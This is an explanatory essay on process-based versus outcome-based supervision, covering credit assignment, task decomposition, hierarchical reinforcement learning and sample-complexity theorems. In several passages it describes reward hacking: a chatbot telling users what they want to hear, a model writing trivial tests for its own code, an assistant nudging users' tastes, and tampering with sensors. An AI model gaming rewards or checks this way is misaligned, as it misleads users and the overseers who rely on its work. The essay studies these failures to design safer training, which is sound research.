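# Splitting hard tasks into subtasks with shorter training horizons, and the evidence on process-based supervision

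## What process supervision and a shorter horizon mean

Process supervision trains a machine-learning system by giving it feedback on each step of its work. Outcome supervision, which is more common, gives feedback based only on the final result. Process supervision is like a maths teacher marking each line of a student's working instead of just the final answer. For language models, the steps are those in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines the two terms in this usual way.

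The choice matters most for long tasks, such as setting vaccine policy, where the effects take decades to appear. Some researchers therefore propose task decomposition, which means dividing a long task into subtasks that a system can do, and a supervisor can judge, separately. They would then train the system only to do well on its current subtask. They hope this will produce useful work where there are no results to learn from, and avoid training systems to cheat on a measure of results. They would also give something up, which is easier to see after an explanation of how training on results works.

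### How reinforcement learning assigns credit

The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines reinforcement learning in its *Introduction* as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. The learner isn't told which actions to take, so it has to find out by trying them. The reward is a single number that arrives after a step, and the policy is the rule that picks the next step given the situation so far. With a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is the text up to now, and the step may be a token (a word or part of one), a line of reasoning or a call to an outside tool.

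The learner tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole attempt, r₁ + r₂ + … up to the last step. In chess every term is zero until the game ends, so the rewards don't show which of forty moves won it. This is the credit assignment problem. The common method for language models gives every token in an attempt the same credit, without working out which tokens mattered. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two of them right. The right ones score 1, the others 0, and the average is 0.25. Training then makes every token in the two good attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the six bad ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. (Real methods rescale these numbers.) Over many problems, helpful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, and the errors in credit partly cancel.

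Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts. Attempts have become longer. Zhang puts a solution to a grade-school problem at about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Agents that browse or write code go through 10 to 100 or more rounds of acting and reading the response. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens. If such an attempt fails because of a wrong tool call in round 3, equal credit penalizes dozens of sound later actions as much as the mistake.

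A finer method estimates the value of each situation, meaning the total reward the learner can expect from there onwards, and assigns blame to any step that lowers it. Sutton and Barto warn that values are much harder to determine than rewards, since the learner has to estimate them from experience. The aim is still to improve one measure of the final result. Adjusting every part of a system for this purpose is called end-to-end optimisation, and credit assignment determines how to adjust each part.

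Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. One of their examples is a chatbot that learns from human ratings to tell users what they want to hear. Sutton and Barto give an older example in their chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them but lose the game. They conclude that a reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

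That advice suits chess, where the rules define winning exactly and winning is all the designer wants. It seems to count against process supervision, which judges how a task is done, but for an open-ended task such as dialogue, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it is hard to write down a reward that matches the intention at all. A designer who cannot measure the real goal has to choose between an imperfect measure of results and an imperfect measure of steps.

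### From process-based to outcome-based systems

Ought, an alignment research non-profit (Pace, 2020, *Ought*), published the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun in 2022. The essay places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. People build process-based systems from task decompositions they understand, and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Outcome-based systems rely on end-to-end optimisation and supervision of final results.

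A system made of separate parts is not necessarily process-based. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games or built-in rules. It has three networks: one turns observations into an internal state, the second predicts the next state after an action, and the third estimates how good a state is and which move to make. Training tunes all three together to win, so the second network, which looks like a model of the world, only has to be useful to the other two and need not represent anything a person would recognise as the state of a game.

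Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrate the process end with a literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. They first clarify what kind of iron and what benefit they mean, then search for candidate papers. For each paper, they ask whether it addresses the question in a similar population, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. They throw out the papers that fail and synthesise the rest. If nothing is left, they relax the question and search again. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this is far from a great process. It still has the property they want, because a supervisor can check whether a paper reports a randomised trial without knowing whether iron supplements work.

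Most systems, they expect, will sit somewhere in the middle, and they show this with three ways to build a question-answering system:

- **Outcome-based:** train one neural network to map questions to answers, perhaps with a document search that the same training tunes.
- **Process-based:** train separate networks to turn questions into search queries, to pull relevant extracts from what comes back, and to condense long answers into short ones. Each learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own job.
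- **In between:** keep those pieces, but let the query writer learn whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers, as in OpenAI's web-browsing system WebGPT.

The third design looks almost the same as the second from outside, but its query writer's job is no longer to write a good query. It could learn to fetch sources that please the raters even when better ones exist.

The process-based design relies on the hypothesis that sophisticated reasoning can be broken into many small, mostly independent tasks, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* calls factored cognition. The designer can divide the task, or the system can divide it as it goes, since deciding how to divide a task is itself a subtask.

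Little of this was new in 2022, as Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge. They give most of the credit to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind. Christiano had earlier proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action an overseer would rate highest, and amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to AI assistants. Ought made this kind of decomposition its research programme. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) brought the contrast between process and outcome supervision into the technical literature later that year, in the DeepMind paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They cite Ought's essay and informal discussion for the framing, and claim only to be the first to discuss it in an empirical paper.

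### Four choices that people run together

Ought's two poles differ in several ways at once, but a designer has four choices to make and can make each one separately.

One choice is whether to split the task at all. A single model can write the whole literature review, or separate models can each do part of the work. MuZero and WebGPT show that this choice alone doesn't determine what the models learn to do.

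Another is how often feedback comes, once per attempt or at every step. Feedback at every step can still train a system only for the final result, without supervising the process. According to Sutton and Barto, designers often give a robot in a maze a reward of −1 for every time step before it escapes. Say the robot stands at a junction where the left turn reaches the exit in 3 moves and the right turn in 10. The rewards add up to −3 for left and −10 for right, so training on the sum teaches it to go left. The robot gets a reward after every move, but those rewards measure only how soon it gets out, and nobody has judged whether any single move was sensible.

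A step's label can come from a judgement of the step itself or from what happened afterwards. Uesato and colleagues trained reward models, which score another model's work, on each kind of label. If a four-line solution has a mistake in the third line and ends in a wrong answer, all four lines are labelled "incorrect" for the outcome reward model (ORM). For the process reward model (PRM), human annotators mark the first major mistake, so the first two lines are labelled "correct" and the last two "incorrect". If a second mistake cancelled the first and the final answer came out right, all four ORM labels would change to "correct", but the PRM labels would stay the same. A policy that chooses each line to maximise the ORM's score is therefore maximising the estimated chance of a correct final answer.

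Uesato and colleagues note that a person evaluating a step may judge the step itself or defer to how its results turned out, so human labels can also reflect outcomes. "Process supervision" covers feedback on each step from any source, so readers need to know where the labels came from to interpret a claim about it.

What remains is how far back credit flows. When training adjusts a step, it normally counts that step's reward and all the later ones, usually at a discount:

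r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The optimisation horizon is how many of these terms count. When γ is close to 1, a step gets credit for rewards far in the future. When γ is 0, only r₁ counts, which Farquhar and colleagues call myopic optimisation. The optimisation horizon is different from the task horizon, which is how long the task takes from start to result. A system can work on a thousand-step task even if its training counts only the immediate reward for each step.

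With a one-step horizon, the robot in the maze can't learn which way to turn, because both turns score −1. Shortening the horizon removes the foresight that came from later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful a step will be, made before anyone sees what the step leads to. But a long horizon can cause problems even when every step is rewarded. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to use an early step to make a later one easy, for instance by writing trivial tests for its own code.

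All of this depends on what counts as a step, and people who use the same terms disagree about that. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reports in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that it took him a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what the writer Holden Karnofsky meant by the term. In Karnofsky's version, a system might think for five hours where no one can see it and then propose to send an email. That is one step, provided the system had no contact with the outside world in the meantime. The supervisor judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and the training signal reaches only what the system did since its previous step. Byrnes reads Stuhlmüller and Byun as caring instead about keeping hidden computation small, and they do write that limiting it would make it easier to know what each component is doing. The size of a step matters because training within it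 is still end-to-end, so it rewards whatever thinking leads to an output the judge likes.

### Two arguments and the premise they share

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to supervise process. The first is about tasks whose results come late or never. Spelled out, with one premise that they leave mostly implicit (the last), it goes like this:

1. Some important tasks produce usable results too slowly or too expensively to train on. Their examples include forecasts over decades, policy, institutional planning and alignment research.
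2. Outcome supervision needs plenty of results, so it favours tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations.
3. The slow tasks reduce to short subtasks that make sense on their own.
4. A supervisor can demonstrate or judge each subtask well without seeing the final result.
5. Good pieces, combined in a sensible way, make a good whole.

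It follows that process supervision can train systems for work that outcome supervision can't. The first two premises are fairly safe, though a model that learned from results on quick tasks might carry some of the skill over to slow ones. The argument depends mainly on the last three, which Stuhlmüller and Byun support with cases where people trust a process before they see a result. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment plan and its modules were well understood. This is decent evidence for engineering, but it is much less clear whether a thirty-year policy forecast can be divided into modules in the same way.

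The second argument is that any measure of long-term results can be gamed, because it is a proxy and will not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. A strong enough optimiser will raise the proxy by the easiest route, and if that route is tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution, training will eventually find it. To avoid this, Ought proposes building the system from components whose roles people understand, each chosen because there are reasons to think it will fill its role.

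Uesato and colleagues explain the same point in terms of incentives. An assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction over many conversations gains by nudging users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Suppose instead that users rate each action separately, and each rating counts only towards that action's reward. A nudge may still change the users, but their later, higher ratings don't add to the nudge's reward, so training does not select for it.

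This second argument requires both that the supervisor label each step before seeing its results and that no credit flow back from later steps. If labels are assigned after the results are in, a one-step horizon does not help, because the label already reflects any gamed result. Honest judgement of each step does not help much if credit flows back from later steps, because training can then reward an early step for making a favourable later judgement more likely. The argument does not logically require splitting the task, since a year's project could be treated as a single step, with someone approving or rejecting the plan. But that person would have to judge the whole project in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that very long or consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate. So in practice the second argument relies on the same premise as the first, that the task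 must divide into pieces a supervisor can judge.

A system with no incentive to game results still gains by making a step look better to the judge than it is. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address reward hacks that fit inside one step. Removing an incentive from reinforcement learning also does not rule out bad behaviour that a model learned some other way.

It is unclear how often the shared premise holds. Uesato and colleagues mention the layout of computer chips. A designer can optimise a layout for power consumption and area without knowing why it works, whereas supervising the process would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel. The email may be an excellent idea, but a supervisor who has not followed the project can see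 only that it sounds reasonable, as would a great many other emails. Because only the supervisor's verdict guides the system, Byrnes argues, she would have to be able to pick out the proposal that moves the project forward from a thousand or a million similar ones, not just confirm that it is good. He thinks this may require her to redo much of the project herself.

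## Theory: what is gained and lost by splitting a task

Byrnes objected that a step can look sensible and still be the wrong one for the project. Researchers can measure how much such a step worsens the result if the problem is small enough. Those in reinforcement learning were doing this by the late 1990s, when they divided tasks into subtasks to speed up learning.

### Options and what they leave out

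*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes a subtask as an option, which has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A basic action, such as moving one square, is an option that lasts one step. A learner can therefore choose among options in the same way as among actions, and the standard methods for planning and learning still apply.

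Sutton and colleagues try this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They supply eight options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. The planner works out the value of each square, starting next to the goal and moving outwards one square per round when it uses only basic actions. If the goal is in a hallway, the hallway options let the planner advance a whole room per round and find the best policy after two rounds.

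If the goal is in the middle of a room, a planner with only hallway options cannot solve the task, because none of them stops there. In general, the best result available from a fixed set of options may be worse than the best possible result. Restoring the basic actions removes this limit but gives the planner more to consider. Sutton and colleagues cite work in which extra options slowed planning.

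### The nearest door

In Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, the agent learns a policy for each subtask, whereas the hallway options came with ready-made policies. A programmer designs the hierarchy and specifies when each subtask stops and which actions or smaller subtasks it can use. The programmer also sets a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that depends on where the subtask stops and counts only in that subtask's training.

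Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. Fetching and delivering the passenger are separate subtasks, and both use a smaller subtask for driving to a given place. The taxi can ignore the passenger's destination while fetching, and whether anyone is on board while driving. It can therefore reuse what it learns about driving to the passenger when it makes the delivery.

He calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if no policy that fits the hierarchy earns more reward over the whole task. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. A hierarchically optimal policy can earn less reward than the best possible policy because the hierarchy may rule that policy out, as the hallway options did, and a recursively optimal policy can earn less even when the hierarchy allows it.

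Suppose a robot has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next, at a cost of 1 per move. (The set-up is Dietterich's, with different distances.) The room has two doors, and the designer makes leaving it a separate subtask:

| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the door | 3 | 4 |
| Moves from the door to the goal | 10 | 5 |
| Moves in all | 13 | 9 |
| Subtask's reward with no exit bonus | −3 | −4 |
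| Subtask's reward with an exit bonus of −10 or −5 | −13 | −9 |

Without a bonus, the robot learns to take the near door, because −3 is better than −4. This choice is optimal for the subtask, but the whole trip takes 13 moves instead of the possible 9. The subtask's optimisation horizon ends at the door, so the ten moves after it don't affect the choice.

In the last row, the designer fixes this by adding a pseudo-reward at each door equal to minus the remaining distance. The far door now scores better, and the recursively optimal policy becomes the best policy overall, without any credit flowing back from the second room. But the designer has to know something about what lies beyond the doors. From this starting square, a rough idea is enough, since any bonus that favours the far door by more than 1 will work. A robot that stands 1 move from the near door and 5 from the far one should also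 take the far door (10 moves in total against 11), but only a bonus that favours it by more than 4 will make it do so. At 1 and 7 moves, the near door is better, so the bonus must favour the far door by less than 6. To get every square right, the designer has to know the difference in remaining distance almost exactly. In process supervision, this knowledge has to come from the overseer's approval.

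Dietterich writes that the programmer must guess these values. He describes one way to learn them instead, due to Dean and Lin, which starts with guesses, trains all the subtasks, measures how well the whole task goes from each door, corrects the guesses and repeats. This converges on a hierarchically optimal policy, but it requires solving the whole problem repeatedly, which is not always faster than leaving the task undivided. It also brings information about results back into the training of each subtask, which process supervision aims to avoid.

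The problem does not arise when a subtask can end in only one way. If the room has a single door, the quickest way out is also part of the quickest way to the goal. Similarly, splitting a calculation should do little harm if each line has one correct result. Splitting could do much more harm when a subtask is to summarise a paper, because thousands of summaries are acceptable and some are far more useful for the next step.

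### What a subtask can ignore

Dietterich accepts the loss because it makes policies easier to learn and reuse. A robot that leaves by the nearest door doesn't need to know where the goal is, so it can use the same policy for any goal. To choose the door well, it would have to take the goal's location into account, so it would have more to learn and could reuse less. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that MAXQ lets a programmer decide this separately for each subtask, by passing in the relevant facts where they matter and leaving them out elsewhere.

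In one navigation test with 100 locations and 100 possible goals, an ordinary learner with no hierarchy stored 40,000 values. MAXQ stored about 12,400 and learned roughly three times as fast. When Dietterich kept the hierarchy but made every subtask track the full situation, it learned much more slowly than the ordinary learner. So MAXQ was faster because each subtask could ignore some information, while splitting the task without that slowed learning. The ordinary learner did end up with the better policy, though by only about one move per trip.

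Splitting a task can also cause failures that the undivided task would not have. Suppose the robot can move back from the second room into the first, and the programmer ends the second room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it. The first room's subtask then sends it in again, and the loop repeats forever.

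Dietterich found a similar problem in a larger maze. In a subtask for getting out of a hallway, the robot would always step back into the room where it started, because that was the easiest exit, unless he required it to reach a different intersection. This reward hack fits inside one subtask. He compares MAXQ with a rival method that lets reward from the whole task reach each subtask. The rival method does not have this problem, because stepping back does not help the robot reach the final goal. This counts against the hope that a short horizon reduces gaming, since cutting off later rewards also removes a check on badly specified subtasks.

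Some results don't belong to any single subtask. If the taxi has a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel, the driving subtask cannot learn to predict the penalty unless it keeps track of fuel, which is irrelevant to choosing a route. Dietterich has the programmer assign the penalty to the top-level task, which decides when to refuel. He expects this to be easy in most cases, and it was in the problems he studied. It is harder to decide where to assign the penalty when a literature review is accurate in every part but still misleads its reader.

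### Errors over many steps

Splitting a task also changes what a system can do about mistakes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and no later step can repair an earlier one. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The same calculation applies to an undivided system that works through the same steps without correcting itself.

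Separate steps make it possible to try each one three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three attempts are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. Over 100 steps, the chance of success rises to about 97%, for three times the work. Spending the same work on three complete attempts would not help. At least two of them would be right only about 30% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. A majority vote improves on one attempt only if each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong, and in this example that is true of the steps but not of the whole task.

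All of this assumes that the three attempts fail independently, which may not be true when the same model makes them. Suppose the model gets one step in a thousand wrong on every attempt, while its other errors are independent and bring the total error rate to 1%. Voting then leaves an error rate of about 0.12% per step, and the whole task succeeds about 88% of the time. More votes can't raise this above about 90%, which is the chance that none of the 100 steps is one the model always gets wrong. If all its errors are of this kind, voting doesn't help and the chance of success is back to 37%. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), language models completed more than a million steps with voting on each step, because their errors were sufficiently uncorrelated.

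### Checking a system by its parts

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, make a related argument about self-driving cars, whose acceptable failure rate ε is tiny. A system that fails at twice that rate fails on average once in every 1/(2ε) examples, so testing whether it is good enough as a single unit takes on the order of 1/ε examples. They expect training such a system to take several orders of magnitude more examples than testing it.

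They then consider a system of modules with clear jobs, such as avoiding other cars. A module of this kind fails only when several things go wrong together, for example when both the camera and the radar miss a car that is in a dangerous position. The argument needs these events to be nearly independent. They call one event *c*-approximately independent of others if it is at most *c* times as likely when the others have happened. (In the voting example, where an attempt fails 1% of the time, *c* is 1 if the attempts are independent and 100 if they always fail together.)

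Suppose that three events would have to coincide, each with a probability of one in a million, and that *c* is 1.1. The chance of all three is then at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and confirming such a rate by testing end to end would take around 10¹⁸ examples. By their formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurred would support the one-in-a-million figures at 95% confidence. In this sense, they conclude, the end-to-end approach can need exponentially more examples.

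For the complete system, they prove that

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure probabilities) + P(system fails when every module works),

provided that on at least half of all inputs no module fails. They assume the last term is close to zero, and their example of what it covers is a tyre that suddenly explodes. But it also covers every accident that happens because the designers chose the wrong modules. To confirm by testing that this term is below ε, a tester would again need on the order of 1/ε examples. Near-independence is just as hard to confirm, because the tester would have to observe the rare coincidences themselves. The saving in data therefore depends on what the designers already know about roads and sensors. This may be good knowledge, for instance that a car directly ahead is easier to detect than one at the edge of the picture.

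### Tasks that become learnable

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves a result about training itself. Its main example is a puzzle called bit-subset parity. The learner sees a string of *d* bits and has to say whether the number of 1s in a certain half of the positions is odd or even, without being told which half. The puzzle is hard because a learner that has identified all but one of the relevant positions still does no better than a coin toss, so training on final answers gives it almost no feedback on partial progress.

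With intermediate supervision, the training data also include the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the answer. If the string has eight bits and positions 1, 4, 5 and 8 matter, the labels are the parity of bits 1 and 4, then of bits 5 and 8, and then of all four. Each label depends on only two earlier values, so each is easy to learn.

During training, the model is given the correct labels for earlier steps, but in use it has to rely on its own predictions. Wies and colleagues show that its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its error rates on the separate steps. If the number of steps is manageable, making each step accurate is therefore enough to make the final answer accurate.

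Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent neural network given the intermediate labels can learn parity to any error rate above zero, and that the number of training updates it needs grows only polynomially with *d* and with the inverse of that error rate. They also prove that without the labels, a neural network stays close to guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially with *d*. This second result holds only for full gradient descent, in which every update uses all the data. They note that other researchers have shown that training on small random samples can learn parities efficiently from a specially constructed starting point.

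The general version covers any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Such a function has a polynomial-size circuit of simple gates, each with a fixed number of inputs. If the training data include the correct output of every gate, the same network can learn the function efficiently. For some of these functions, no polynomial-time algorithm that learns from final answers alone can do noticeably better than guessing. This impossibility result depends on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory.

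Wies and colleagues also trained Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to compute parity on strings of 8 to 256 bits. At 32 bits, a model the size of BERT-base (a widely used language model from 2018) learned nothing from final answers in more than 2 million updates, but learned the task easily with the intermediate labels. This is reassuring because the proof covers a much simpler network, although theorists favour parity precisely because ordinary training fails on it.

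### Too few examples or too much computation

A learner without intermediate labels might fail because it has seen too few examples, or because working out what the examples imply would take too long. More recent work separates these causes by studying a rule that writes one token at a time and comparing a learner that sees every token with one that sees only the last.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when the learner sees every token, the number of examples it needs does not depend on the length of the chain. This holds for any class of rules with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. When the learner sees only the last token, the number of examples grows at most in proportion to the length, and earlier work had found classes for which it grows that fast.

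*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) limits how many more examples are needed to learn from final tokens than from whole chains. For chains of *M* tokens, learning from final tokens to an error rate of ε takes at most about 40*M*/ε times as many examples as learning from whole chains to an error rate of ε/24. This factor grows linearly rather than exponentially with the length of the chain. With 100 tokens and a 1% error rate, it is 400,000.

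The proof relies on trying every possible way to fill in the missing tokens. With 100 examples of 100 tokens each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, too many for any computer to try. So the final answers may contain enough information even when extracting it is infeasible. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes a case from earlier work where this difficulty is proven, again under standard assumptions. When the rule is a simple linear classifier applied repeatedly, learning from final results is computationally hard, even though learning to predict each next token is efficient.

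In other tasks, the steps are harder to learn than the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a class of rules whose first token is an entry from an arbitrary table and whose second token is always 0. A learner judged only on the second token needs no examples, but one that must learn the single-step rule needs more examples as the table grows. The construction is artificial, but a supervisor who insists on a particular way of working may likewise have to teach a great deal that doesn't affect the result.

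### Where the decomposition comes from

All the favourable results assume that someone already has a good decomposition. Sutton and colleagues take the subgoals as given and leave open where they come from, and Dietterich relies on the programmer to supply the hierarchy. The assumption is strongest in the parity puzzle. To write down the parity of each relevant pair, the teacher has to know which bits are relevant, which is exactly what the learner is trying to find. In the general theorem, the teacher has to know the output of every gate in a circuit, and a proof that such a circuit exists doesn't show how to find it.

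These theorems are about teaching a model a procedure that people can already carry out. That fits Ought's literature review reasonably well, since a reviewer can list the steps and do each of them. The theorems don't show that a thirty-year policy forecast can be divided into steps. The learnability theorems also assume that every step is labeled correctly. They do not cover a supervisor who approves a step merely because it looks good, so they are not evidence for or against the argument that process supervision prevents gaming.

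Wies and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which tasks need decomposition and which ones end-to-end training can solve. They also leave open how much supervision is enough. Their parity result uses a number of intermediate labels proportional to the string's length, and they do not know whether a small fixed number would give a similar advantage.

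## Theory: feedback on each step against feedback on the result

Wies and colleagues' learner saw the correct output of every step. Often, a learner instead tries something and gets only a score, either for each step or for the whole attempt. Most people expect scores for whole attempts to be harder to learn from, because of the credit assignment problem.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the disadvantage of feedback on the result alone is smaller than it looks. They prove that, under certain conditions, a learner with only this feedback needs to see modestly more attempts than one with feedback on each step, even for long tasks.

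### Recovering step rewards from totals

The learner works from a fixed set of attempts made by an earlier policy and cannot make new ones. Each attempt, or trajectory, has *H* steps, and each step earns a reward. The rewards add up to a total between 0 and 1, and under outcome supervision the learner sees only this total. A step's label here is its true share of the total, not a supervisor's opinion of the step.

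Jia and colleagues fill in the missing step rewards by regression. They pick the candidate reward model whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the observed totals. For example, if two attempts differ only in their last action and one scores 0.1 more, its last action must be worth 0.1 more than the other's. The regression combines many such comparisons. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then run on the completed data.

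The trouble is that the learner wants to use these rewards to judge a new policy, which behaves differently from the one that produced the data. How far the errors can grow depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the new policy does. There are two ways to measure it:

- **Trajectory coverage:** the largest ratio, over all whole trajectories, of the new policy's probability of producing that trajectory to the old policy's.
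- **State-action coverage:** the largest such ratio over single steps, comparing how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there.

Suppose each attempt passes through 20 forks, and the left and right paths from each fork meet again before the next one. The old policy chooses left or right with equal probability, while the new policy always makes the same 20 choices. The old policy produces that sequence on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, so the trajectory ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million. But because the paths rejoin, the old policy reaches every fork in every attempt and goes each way half the time, so the state-action ratio is only 2.

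Researchers had generally believed that outcome supervision depends on the trajectory ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that the state-action ratio is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the new policy's estimated value is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where C is the state-action ratio, n is the number of attempts in the data and |R| is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct. To bring the error down to ε, the learner therefore needs on the order of H³C/ε² attempts, times the logarithm. With 20 forks, H³C is 16,000, against about a million for the trajectory ratio. With 40 forks it is 128,000, against about a trillion.

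Totals can be enough, even though a reward model can get a total right while its step rewards are wrong. Suppose two paths lead into a fork and two lead out. The model overrates one path in by 0.2, underrates the other by 0.2, and makes the opposite errors on the two paths out. The errors cancel when an overrated path is followed by an underrated one, or the reverse. But a policy that sees only the current fork cannot base its path out on its path in. If it picks each path by coin toss, the errors add up to 0.4 in one direction or the other in half the attempts, so regression on the totals rules out the model. The proof generalises this by showing that where many trajectories pass through the same situation, a model that fits the totals well must also fit the parts before and after that situation well.

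Outcome supervision can still require more data than process supervision. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that with good coverage it takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in the worst case, and compare this with an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² for process supervision. (They allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so their powers of H are not comparable with those of Jia and colleagues.) The extra factor of H appears even in a chain with one situation and two actions per step, so it comes only from compressing H rewards into one label. For a 20-step task, that could mean about 20 times as many attempts, which is a large increase but far below a factor of a million.

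### Text that never merges

The state-action ratio stays small in the example with forks only because the paths meet again. When a language model writes, the situation is usually the whole text so far, and two different texts never become the same. The last situation then identifies the entire trajectory, so the state-action ratio at the last step equals the trajectory ratio. In the example, this would raise the state-action ratio from 2 to 2²⁰. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimisation, a method that trains language models on comparisons between answers. They expect their bound to help more in areas such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same physical state.

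Standard guarantees for process supervision also depend on the state-action ratio, so they weaken for text too. This follows from the paper's definitions but is not stated in it. For text, the theorem therefore compares two guarantees that are both too weak to be useful, and it does not prove that language models learn equally well from either kind of feedback.

Learning can be easy even when the guarantee is weak. Suppose each of the 20 choices adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever the other choices were, and the totals contain no noise. Then 21 well-chosen attempts are enough to work out how much each choice adds, even if every situation records the whole history. The coverage ratio doesn't account for this kind of regularity. Ren and Xie mention more refined measures that do, but use the simple ratio because their subject is the feedback.

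### When totals hide what step rewards reveal

Jia and colleagues' result also requires a fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning for language models usually generates new attempts during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses its own attempts. The analysis uses coverability, the best state-action ratio that any one dataset could achieve against every policy at once. If coverability is bounded, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of H³/ε² attempts with outcome rewards, which is within a factor of about H of what a comparable method needs with step rewards.

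Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail here. An early mistake in the model can keep the learner, in the worst case permanently, in a region where further attempts don't correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating the rewards and values together. Their general algorithm requires a lot of computation, but they give a simpler one for tasks in which each action has a deterministic effect.

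They also show that the gap can be exponential. They construct a family of two-step tasks whose rewards depend on *d* hidden numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² attempts. A learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of attempts exponential in *d* to come within 0.1 of the best result, even though it knows how actions change the situation.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Let *x* measure how close the learner's choice is to a hidden target. The reward for the first step is *x*, and the reward for the second is 0.5 − *x* when *x* is below 0.5 and zero otherwise. The total is therefore 0.5 whenever *x* is below 0.5, so a learner that sees only the total can't tell which of those choices are closer to the target. It could tell from the first step's reward, which rises steadily as the choice gets closer. When the target is a direction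 in a space of many dimensions, almost no random guess is close enough to change the total.

In Ren and Xie's hardest case, an attempt succeeds only if every step does. A long calculation is more like this than like a task where the rewards for each step are added up. If each of 20 forks has one right direction and the data come from choosing directions by coin toss, about one attempt in a million succeeds, and the failures all look alike. Their bound implies that, in the worst case, any learner needs more than 260,000 attempts just to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8. If each choice were labeled right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal all 20 right directions.

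The state-action ratio is still only 2, so good coverage does not help when success is all-or-nothing. Recording in each situation whether anything has gone wrong so far would turn the result back into a sum, but the old policy would then almost never reach the last fork without a mistake, and the ratio would return to 2²⁰.

A trained language model does better than a coin toss at each step, so outcome supervision can have plenty of successes to learn from. For example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, independently, completes the whole chain about 12% of the time. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) quantifies this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct response. If the model already produces that response with probability α, a method that makes rewarded responses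 more likely needs a number of attempts that grows roughly as 1/α.

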